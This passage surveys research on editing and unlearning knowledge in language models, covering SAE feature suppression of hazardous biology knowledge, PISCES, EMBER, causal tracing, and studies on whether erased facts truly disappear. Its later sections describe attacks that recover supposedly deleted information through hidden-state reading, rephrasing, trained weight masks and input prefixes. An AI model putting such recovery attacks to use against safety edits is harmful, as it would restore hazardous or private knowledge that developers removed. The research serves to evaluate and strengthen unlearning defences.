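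An experiment on images partly shows what the edit removes. The researchers trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels for a tenth of the images. The network could learn these labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of these images for which it gave the memorised label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share for which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. With the memorised answers suppressed, the network mostly gave the answer it would have inferred from similar images.

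In the language model, the edit also damaged abilities it was not meant to remove. The table shows the range of scores for each kind of test.

| Ability | Score after the edit, as a percentage of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics that requires arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

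In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same chain of reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit damaged recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed little. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or calculates with precise mechanisms needed for few other inputs, since both would have low average curvature.

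This method can't target a single passage, and its suppression is incomplete. When the researchers varied where the prompt began, the edited 7B model's average exact match with the original text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim that the method fully removes memories, and they expect further training to bring some of them back.

### Why one neuron serves several ideas

Deleting a neuron is only precise if the neuron does one thing, and many don't. A model represents far more ideas than a hidden state has dimensions, so the directions for different ideas overlap and a neuron can contribute to several of them. A single idea can also involve many neurons.

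Suppose the direction for wizards is (1, 0), the direction for football is (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron's value vector is (4.2, 1.6), which is 3 times the wizard direction plus 2 times the football direction. Deleting the neuron removes both ideas. Projecting out the wizard direction leaves (0, 1.6) and also removes some of the football part, because the two directions overlap. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves exactly the football part, (1.2, 1.6), but the editor has to know both directions and how much of each the vector contains.

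A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates these directions from a large sample of a model's hidden states. It approximates each hidden state h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The vectors d are the features, b is a constant vector, and the numbers z measure how strongly each feature is active. Training reduces the error of the approximation and penalises large values of z, so that only a few features are active at a time. One SAE for the small language model Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features for hidden states of 2,304 numbers, and about 59 of those features are active for a typical token. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, although nobody specifies the topics in advance.

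### Suppressing features at run time

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used such features to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in two small Gemma models. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about topics such as dangerous viruses. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only the questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B, the older model.

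One feature in Gemma 2B responded to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. Setting this feature to zero wherever it was active had no effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer a probability of more than 99%. The model switched to a wrong answer, with an equally high probability, only when the researchers forced the feature down to about −20. This stronger intervention changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices.

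If the feature had supplied the knowledge, setting it to zero should have had some effect. The negative value may instead have pushed the hidden state somewhere the rest of the network couldn't process normally. Farrell and colleagues tested this by adding random features, instead of the biology features, at large negative values whenever the biology features fired. This suppressed biology knowledge much less than the original edit did in Gemma 2 2B. It worked just as well as the original in Gemma 2B, so the edit to that model may only detect the topic and then disrupt the network's processing.

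Editing 10 to 20 features together stopped Gemma 2 2B from correctly answering a large part of the biology questions. At similar levels of suppression, this lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, though it appeared to raise the loss on ordinary web text less. Like other run-time edits, it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, because the weights don't change.

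Standard features are also too broad for some requests. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, attribute this to the training objective. If hidden states are sums of unrelated components, the approximation error is the sum of Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ), where Eⱼ is the typical squared size of component j and Cⱼ is the share of it that the features capture. In a Qwen model trained on TOFU, the typical squared size of the three strongest directions of general background was about 329 times that of what was specific to the authors to be forgotten. Capturing another 1% of that background would therefore lower the error more than three times as much as capturing the target completely. Their own SAE, SCALPEL, adds a training objective that rewards features for responding to different paraphrases about the same author and not to retained text. It suppressed TOFU authors more selectively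 than a standard SAE, but it also works at run time, and Zehavi and colleagues don't claim that it deletes anything from the weights.

### Writing the change into the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that makes a feature edit permanent. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, so an SAE trained on those outputs can also break down the value vectors.

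To find the features for Harry Potter, the editor multiplies each feature by the model's output matrix and looks for features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens are mostly about Harry Potter. A person checks the candidates. The SAE then breaks every value vector into features, and the editor selects the vectors in which a Harry Potter feature is strong compared with its highest value in any neuron. PISCES replaces the feature's strength in these vectors with a negative number, rebuilds each vector, and writes it back into the weights. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because an SAE reproduces its input imperfectly, and small errors across thousands of neurons would damage the model.

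In the example with wizards and football, PISCES might change the wizard coefficient from 3 to −3, giving (−1.8, 1.6). The neuron then suppresses the idea of wizards more strongly than if the coefficient were set to 0, but the weights still contain the wizard direction, with its sign reversed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and asked 50 open-ended questions about each concept. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. Relearning means brief further training on text that covers the concept but doesn't contain the answers. RMU and ELM are fine-tuning methods.

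| Method | Gemma, concept | Gemma, similar topics | Gemma, concept after relearning | Llama, concept | Llama, similar topics | Llama, concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
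| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

PISCES suppressed the concepts slightly better than the next-best method, but its main advantage is that less knowledge came back after relearning. On Gemma, MEMIT appears to match PISCES after relearning, but this may be because MEMIT damaged the model's ability to relearn. It had nearly halved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. On Llama, relearning raised the PISCES score from 7.7% to 65.4%, so most of the suppressed knowledge was still easy to recover.

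The results depended on the SAE's features. PISCES did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and worse on uranium, which didn't. The model also tended to lose more general knowledge when a concept had many selected features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that PISCES edits only MLP layers, while other parts of the network may store knowledge too.

### Editing the token embeddings

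One of those other parts is the embedding matrix. Its vector for "Hogwarts" can already connect the word to Harry Potter, and editing the MLP layers doesn't change that vector. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tests whether this is one reason knowledge returns so easily. Its method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and can be combined with edits to the MLP layers.

EMBER starts with 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It collects the embeddings of all the tokens in them as the columns of a matrix, and approximates that matrix as a product:

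embeddings ≈ ZY

Each column zᵢ of Z is a feature, and Yᵢₜ is the amount of feature i in token t. There are 100 features for Gemma and 200 for Llama. An algorithm alternates between finding the best Z for the current Y and the best Y for the current Z. After each update of Y, it keeps only the largest 1% of each feature's coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so each feature appears in only a small fraction of the tokens.

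EMBER then scores each feature:

ρᵢ = (average of |Yᵢₜ| over tokens found only in concept sentences) / (average of |Yᵢₜ| over tokens found only in neutral sentences)

If a feature's average coefficient is 0.6 for concept tokens and 0.1 for neutral ones, its score ρ is 6. EMBER keeps features with ρ above 2. A language model then describes each feature from its tokens, without being told the concept, and a second query checks whether the description fits. Usually only one to three features per concept remain.

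The last step subtracts those features from the embedding eₜ of every concept token that contains them:

new eₜ = eₜ − δ × (sum of Yᵢₜzᵢ over the concept's features)

With δ = 1, the edit removes exactly the part that the factorisation assigns to the concept. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

SAEs did much worse. One trained on Gemma's hidden states yielded usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it found themes such as magic and witchcraft, while the factorisation found a group of names including Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Hermione. SAEs trained on the embeddings found features for more concepts but still erased much less. An SAE needs large amounts of varied data, but a vocabulary has only one vector per token.

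### Recognising an answer and producing one

The researchers erased 18 concepts, ranging from Harry Potter and golf to heroin and the Second World War, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 50 questions about each concept, once with four options, where guessing scores 25%, and once open-ended. They tested EMBER alone and together with three methods for the MLP layers. Two of these, RMU and CRISP, fine-tune the model. The third, SNMF, factorises the activations of the MLP neurons in a similar way and projects the concept's directions out of both matrices in each layer, so that the layer neither detects the concept nor adds it to the hidden state.

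| Method | Gemma, concept, options | Gemma, concept, open | Gemma, similar topics, open | Llama, concept, options | Llama, concept, open | Llama, similar topics, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 52.3 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 25.3 | 77.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| SNMF | 43.7 | 12.9 | 48.2 | 43.8 | 10.7 | 53.2 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7 | 9.7 | 59.6 | 29.1 | 6.7 | 56.1 |
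| CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 41.9 | 36.9 | 4.8 | 43.4 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 10.1 | 69.1 | 26.9 | 10.8 | 56.0 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 7.3 | 46.0 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 44.9 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 12.0 | 63.8 | 22.2 | 8.1 | 56.4 |

After most of these edits, the models rarely produced the correct answer themselves but still picked it out of four options more often than chance. With CRISP, Gemma answered 2.1% of open questions and 32.9% of multiple-choice questions about the concept correctly. Some of the low open-ended scores reflect general damage, because CRISP also halved Gemma's open-ended accuracy on similar topics. Adding EMBER restored most of that accuracy and improved the multiple-choice result, but Gemma then answered a few more open questions about the concept correctly. General knowledge changed less. With SNMF and EMBER together, MMLU accuracy fell from 54.2% to 51.0% on Gemma and from 65.0%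 to 60.4% on Llama.

For these results, the researchers tuned the settings on multiple-choice questions. When they repeated the experiment on eight concepts with settings tuned on open-ended questions, the gap between the formats widened. PISCES then reduced Llama's open-ended accuracy from 74.5% to 11.0%, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 76.0%. A developer who tested only open-ended questions would have thought the knowledge was almost gone.

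### How much comes back

The researchers then put the edited models through the same kind of relearning and repeated the multiple-choice test. On Llama, accuracy rose to 70% for the model edited with RMU and 76% for the one edited with CRISP, but only to 47% and 52% when EMBER was added. SNMF with EMBER ended at 35%, six points higher than before relearning and ten points above guessing. The differences were smaller on Gemma, where EMBER lowered the final accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. The 35% can't be compared directly with the 65.4% for PISCES in the earlier experiment, because that experiment used open answers and reported accuracy as a share of the original.

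EMBER must do more than remove information from the embeddings. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which erases everything specific to those tokens. Llama still answered 69.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.8% after EMBER. The strength of the edit, δ, is a likely reason for the difference. The researchers tried values up to 200, and erasure kept improving steeply until about 50. At that strength, the edit subtracts fifty times the concept's original contribution and leaves a large component pointing the other way, which probably disrupts the later layers whenever one of these tokens appears.

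### The Prince Harry test

Editing the token "Harry" to erase Harry Potter could also affect what a model outputs about other people named Harry. To check for such effects, the researchers had a language model write prompts that use each edited token in contexts unrelated to the erased concept, then compared the replies before and after the edit. After Harry Potter was erased with SNMF and EMBER, Gemma still correctly described Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex, but responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for more context.

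The model had more trouble with words more closely tied to the concept. After the same edit erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could describe the scent of a rose, but it described a style of music when asked to define romance and got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Across all the concepts, incoherent replies were most common for tokens that rarely occur outside texts about the concept. Methods that don't change the embeddings showed the same pattern, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

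EMBER has other limits. It takes its tokens from English Wikipedia, so an erased concept may remain accessible through words in other languages. Some tokens it labels as belonging to a concept are unrelated to it, and some narrow or rare concepts may leave little trace in the embeddings. The researchers edit only the input embeddings because even small changes to the output matrix badly damaged the model's text. In Gemma, the two matrices are identical before editing, so anyone with the edited weights could copy the intact output matrix over the edited embeddings and undo that part of the erasure.

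## Does locating knowledge show where to edit?

ROME's choice of layer relies on causal tracing. The reasoning seems natural: to change a fact, find the place where the model stores it. But it combines three claims that need different evidence:

- A component carries information if someone can read it there, for example with a probe. The model may not use it.
- A component matters for an answer if disabling or restoring it changes that answer's probability. Causal tracing tests this.
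- Changing a component removes information if nobody can recover it afterwards by asking differently, probing or retraining.

### Tracing doesn't predict which edits succeed

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and three colleagues tested whether the layers that matter most for a fact are also the best ones to edit. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and tried ROME at nine different layers for each. They then compared how well each edit worked with the layer's tracing effect, which is the share of the probability lost to noise that returns when they restore the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers.

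The other number measures the success of the edit:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" is 92.3% normally and 0.1% with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 46.2%, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

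ROME's high success rate partly explains these figures. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase scores, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. Tracing also helped little with the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

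The researchers also tested whether location matters more for deleting a fact than for replacing it, using edits that only lowered the probability of the right answer, such as "Spain" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. Across four editing methods, tracing explained at most 0.3 percentage points more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit at one layer may outweigh what the others add. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 3 points to the score for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 8 points to the score for "Paris". The model then answers "Paris", even though the later layers still add to the score for "Seattle". The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and note that it would be surprising if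 information could enter at almost any layer, since swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it.

The rewrite and erasure scores measure only outputs, so the study shows where an edit can change an answer but not where it would remove the information.

### Finding planted knowledge

Causal tracing may find the wrong place, but this is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows the right one. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore chose where the model would store new information. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of value vectors across all layers and trained only those until the model had memorised it. They then tested whether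 localisation methods could identify the neurons those vectors belong to.

A companion test used passages that models had memorised during ordinary training. The researchers switched off the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model lost the target passage but kept others. The two tests ranked five methods in the same order. The best, Hard Concrete, is adapted from a network-pruning technique. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average.

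All five methods found relevant neurons, but none could cleanly erase one memorised passage while preserving the rest. The neurons that mattered for one passage also mattered for others, so even correctly located neurons can be poor targets for deletion.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong one

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked whether perfect localisation would help. They used fine-tuning methods to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget TOFU's fictitious authors. They first tested three existing localisation methods, using each to choose 10% of the value vectors to train. Training a random 10% balanced forgetting and retaining better than using any of the three methods.

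To rule out poor localisation as the cause, they then fixed the location in advance:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its weights. This model served as the reference.
2. They chose a random 10% of its value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set by training either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

The researchers compared the right and wrong regions using four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. With negative preference optimisation on Llama, for example, the overall trade-off score was 0.619 in the right region and 0.625 in the wrong one. The wrong region did about as well even when they trained it directly to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs at every layer.

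This is strong evidence that different sets of weights can produce the same change in behaviour, but not that they remove information equally well. When training changes only the wrong region, the value vectors trained on the forget set stay unchanged, and the changed weights can only counteract them.

Attempts to recover the information might therefore distinguish the two cases. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group's members could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. They then tried to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

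Precision was measured as the probability that a weight in the forgotten groups shows more sign of the edit than a weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means no targeting. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, scored 0.515. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a simple method that is given the correct weights in advance and scored 0.915.

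The attack fine-tuned each treated model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people. Models treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, and those treated with SimNPO leaked some. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, a method that uses gradients to choose which modules to train, leaked many. But SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers as well as OracleGrad did. OracleGrad and SimNPO also have different training objectives, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location as cleanly as the one by Lee and colleagues.

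Both experiments rely on planted facts, and ordinary training may spread a fact across more weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

### Editing the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localisation does help if it identifies the right stage of the computation. They distinguish fact lookup, in which MLP layers add attributes of the subject to its hidden state, from the later extraction of the answer. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the output, so it may favour the extraction stage. An edit there could leave the attribute in the hidden state, where a different kind of question might still retrieve it.

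They studied how Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B recall which sport an athlete plays. Probes for the sport became much more accurate between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that write the answer to the output, then found the MLPs that contribute most to those components.

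They fine-tuned only the selected components. This tests the choice of location, though it still involves retraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent after they tried to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
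| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still chose basketball in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs reduced that share to 11%. Training the whole model did nearly as well, at 19.6%. Both results are below the 25% expected from guessing.

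In another task, the researchers edited the models to name the wrong sport for some athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge about the other half when the edit had targeted components identified through causal tracing, and about 20% when it had targeted the lookup stage. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes on early layers still identified the true sport almost perfectly.

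The evidence against tracing is stronger than the evidence that the lookup stage is the only suitable place to edit. Training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components worked nearly as well as the lookup edit in the relearning test, and some of these alternatives also did in the probe test on Gemma 2 9B. The proposed explanation for tracing's failure is uncertain too. When the researchers trained masks to switch off weights, the causal tracing mask affected about the same share of weights in the lookup MLPs (0.13%) as in the extraction MLPs (0.15%).

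These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Hase and colleagues also found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where to edit, and they mainly measured success on the edited prompt. By that measure, Guo and colleagues found little difference between locations in their editing tasks. Differences appeared when they changed the format of the question or retrained the model.

Lee and colleagues sampled their regions randomly from every layer, so the right and wrong regions both included neurons from the lookup and extraction stages. The experiment therefore compared sets of neurons, not stages. Neurons within a stage could be largely interchangeable even if the stages are not.

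### Why a fact may have several places

Some models can partly compensate for a disabled component. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in *The Hydra Effect*, another layer made up for some of the loss. A test that disables a single component can therefore underestimate how much that component normally contributes, and deleting the component may not delete the answer.

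Knowledge can also depend on a small number of weights scattered across a model. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit and colleagues (2024) trained masks to find sparse sets of weights in GPT-2 models. Removing such a set stopped a model from expressing a chosen group of facts and did limited damage elsewhere. The weights were spread over many layers, so an editor who changes one matrix would miss most of them.

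Most editing methods target MLP layers, but attention can carry part of a fact too. Guo and colleagues found attention heads beyond layer 2 that affected how their models represented an athlete's sport, though they trained only the MLPs. For text that a model reproduces word for word, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) traces the exact wording to short-range attention connections in the last layers. Token embeddings can also hold links to a concept, so EMBER edits them.

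### A model whose training data are fully known

With an ordinary model, a researcher can't easily tell whether a fact survived an edit or the model inferred it from related text. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoid this problem by generating all the training data. Their model is a small transformer with 31 million parameters and six blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. In the basic version, it learned six attributes for each of 120,000 invented subjects, with 400 possible values per attribute. The attributes were independent, and no token was both a subject and a value.

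Fine-tuning the attention or MLP layer of one block was enough to change a single fact. Activation patching, the kind of intervention used in causal tracing, pointed to the first block as the place where the model processes the subject, and ROME also worked best there. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model to change ten facts, training the last block helped preserve the other facts, and patching largely failed to show this. In this model, the best place to edit depended on the editing method as well as the knowledge.

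A second version tested whether an edit also reaches a fact that is equivalent to the edited one. Two attributes could each be 0 or 1, and they always matched. ROME changed the first attribute every time, but the second changed with it in only 90% of cases. The researchers also tried to erase the first attribute by fine-tuning all the weights to give the same value for every subject. The model learned to do this but mostly kept the original values of the second attribute, so anyone who knew that the attributes matched could use the second to recover the erased values.

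A third version used chains like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing the employer almost never changed the town. The model could learn only about 80,000 subjects accurately instead of 120,000, which suggests that it stored many of the towns separately instead of working them out from the employers.

This model shows that an edit can succeed on its target while the network keeps the same information in another form. There were 400 possible employers and 40 towns, so knowing someone's town would narrow the erased employer down to about ten candidates. But the model is too small, and its language too artificial, to show how often this happens in large models.

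## Is the information gone or only suppressed?

ROME changes only one matrix in one layer. If other layers also support the old fact, it may be recoverable even after an edit that scores perfectly on the edited prompt. Researchers test this by trying to extract the old answer from the edited model.

When an attack gets the right answer from an edited model, the information may have survived the edit, or the answer may have come from somewhere else. An attacker who can try many answers will sometimes guess correctly. An attack that involves training can learn which answers are common, and a prompt that mentions the old answer lets the model copy it. If none of these explains the result, recovery proves that the information was still in the weights. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different attack might succeed.

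### Twenty candidates

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates. They reasoned that someone who can try 20 passwords, or write to 20 email addresses, doesn't need to know in advance which one is right, and that a person who asked a company to delete their address would be unhappy to find it on such a short list.

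In one study, researchers used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply instead of an answer it knew. They did this for 587 CounterFact facts, one at a time, and by the usual measure the edits succeeded almost completely. But one attack converted the hidden states of intermediate layers into vocabulary scores and found the old answer for 38% of the facts. Another automatically reworded the question, sampled several replies and found the old answer for 29%.

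Some of these hits may be lucky guesses. If the question is about someone's native language, 20 candidates will often include the right one even if the model has no information about the person. Guessing is less of a concern for the attacker with a single candidate, who still succeeded 18% of the time by reading hidden states.

As a defence, Patil and colleagues extended the edit to the intermediate layers. Let D(ℓ, y) be the probability of token y when the hidden state at layer ℓ is converted into vocabulary scores. The edit then makes the following as large as possible, averaged over the chosen layers:

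entropy at layer ℓ = −(sum over all tokens y of D(ℓ, y) × log D(ℓ, y))

Entropy is highest when every token is equally probable, so after a successful edit no token stands out for an attacker to read. The table compares this defence with other ways of deleting a fact, all using ROME on CounterFact. The attack columns give the percentage of cases in which the old answer was among the 20 candidates. The first attack column reports the more successful of two hidden-state attacks.

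| Aim of the edit | Hidden-state attack | Rephrasing attack | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Make the old answer improbable | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Give a false answer | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Raise entropy at intermediate layers | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| Make the old answer improbable for paraphrases too | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

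The entropy defence almost stopped the hidden-state attacks, but rewording the question worked nearly as well as before. Someone who had run only the hidden-state attacks would have concluded that the facts were gone. Including paraphrases in the edit protected against only those exact paraphrases. A more aggressive version made rephrasing less successful, but it lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

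Attacks recovered more deleted information after MEMIT edits than after ROME edits. When MEMIT was used to make the model give a meaningless reply, a hidden-state attack found 89% of the answers deleted from zsRE. The same attack still found 40% when the entropy defence was used. Patil and colleagues consider whether spreading an edit over several layers makes it easier to attack, but MEMIT's edits were also weaker than ROME's, which could explain the difference.

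### One mask for thousands of edits

Each ROME edit adds a different matrix to the weights, so undoing one would seem to require knowing which fact it changed. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that it mostly doesn't. They trained a single mask K, a matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplied it entry by entry with the edited matrix Ŵ:

masked matrix = Ŵ ⊙ K

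Each zero in the mask K switches off one weight. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits of CounterFact facts, each with its own edited matrix. The training objective favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, switched off no more than about a tenth of the weights, and kept the outputs close to those of the unedited model. For MEMIT, the researchers made 1,000 edits together and masked only the last edited layer.

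The table shows the results, in per cent, for edits that the mask was not trained on. Before masking, the old answer was the more probable one in at most 7% of cases.

| Method and model | Weights switched off in the masked layer | Old answer more probable than new | Same top prediction as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
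| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

In the two-number example used earlier for ROME, the edit changed the identity matrix into [[0, 0], [1, 1]], so that the key (1, 0) gave (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Switching off the lower-left weight leaves [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and the key then gives (0, 0). The mask removes the new value but does not restore the old one. If a real model returns to its old answer after such a change, the answer must come from other weights. Some of them may be in the same matrix, but many are probably in other layers.

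The mask could also have learned which answers are common. The 3,000 training facts have only 236 different old answers, and the 1,700 test facts have 204, so a mask that favoured common answers would sometimes be right by chance. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the ROME masks on ten kinds of relation that were absent from training. The masks still reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. The drop in Llama suggests that the mask had learned something specific to its training relations, but most of its effect carried over.

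A reversal, however, only requires the old answer to become more probable than the new one, which is less than full recall. CounterFact's new answers were improbable under the original model, so disabling the edit is often enough to cause a reversal, even if the model had learned the fact only weakly. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer an average probability of 4.5%. The experiment is strong evidence that the model's previous behaviour was recoverable after the edits, but weaker evidence about how many facts it had learned.

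Other methods reverse edits without being given any old answers. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Youssef and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to an edited matrix and deleted its strongest components. This removed the edits and moved the outputs back towards those of the original model. The procedure uses only the edited weights, so it can't supply the old answers itself.

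Deleting whole components also removes edits that someone may want to keep. Jiang and colleagues instead learn which entries within the strongest components to shrink, using only the edited model and a list of the subjects and relations to restore. In one test of ROME on GPT-2 XL, this left 74% of the edited model's predictions for the edits to be kept unchanged, compared with 21% when the components were deleted. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits remain partly separable inside the matrix, at least when there aren't too many.

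### Why the new answer wins

If the old fact is still stored, something must stop it from reaching the output. Holmov and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer edited by ROME added 4.55 to the score of the new answer, compared with the 0.13 that the same layer added to the score of the true answer in the unedited model.

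The attention layers above the edited layer also added much more than usual, while the later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. Holmov and colleagues propose that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the subject's hidden state, which later attention layers carry to the final token. In their account, the old fact is still stored but has little influence on the answer. They call this overattention. It resembles the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that an edit can outweigh what other layers add, but it gives attention a specific role.

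The pattern was less clear in Llama 3.2, where the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly and the main increase came from attention in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the increase in attention in both models.

To test whether edits depend on the masked weights, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and the fall was similar across different relations. This shows that most edits need those weights, though more than a third still succeeded without them. The test doesn't isolate attention, because the mask changes the edited layer's output and everything that follows from it. A more direct test would leave that output alone and limit only how strongly later attention responds to it. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from losing any tenth of the layer.

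### Recovery without changing the weights

A mask requires access to the weights, and changing the weights might itself create the behaviour that researchers are trying to find. Baser and colleagues avoided this by changing only the input. They trained one prefix of 16 vectors, placed before every question, to make an edited model return to its old answers. They used 1,000 edited facts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

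Baser and colleagues tested the prefixes on held-out facts, using the same 15 combinations of model and editing method on which they had measured efficacy. With a prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80% of these facts, with a range of 72% to 86% across the combinations. A mask of the kind Holmov and colleagues used averaged 73% in the same comparison. Prefixes also worked on models edited with methods the prefixes had not been trained on, averaging between 74% and 83%. When the prefix was restricted to ordinary text, which a user could type, it recovered 49%.

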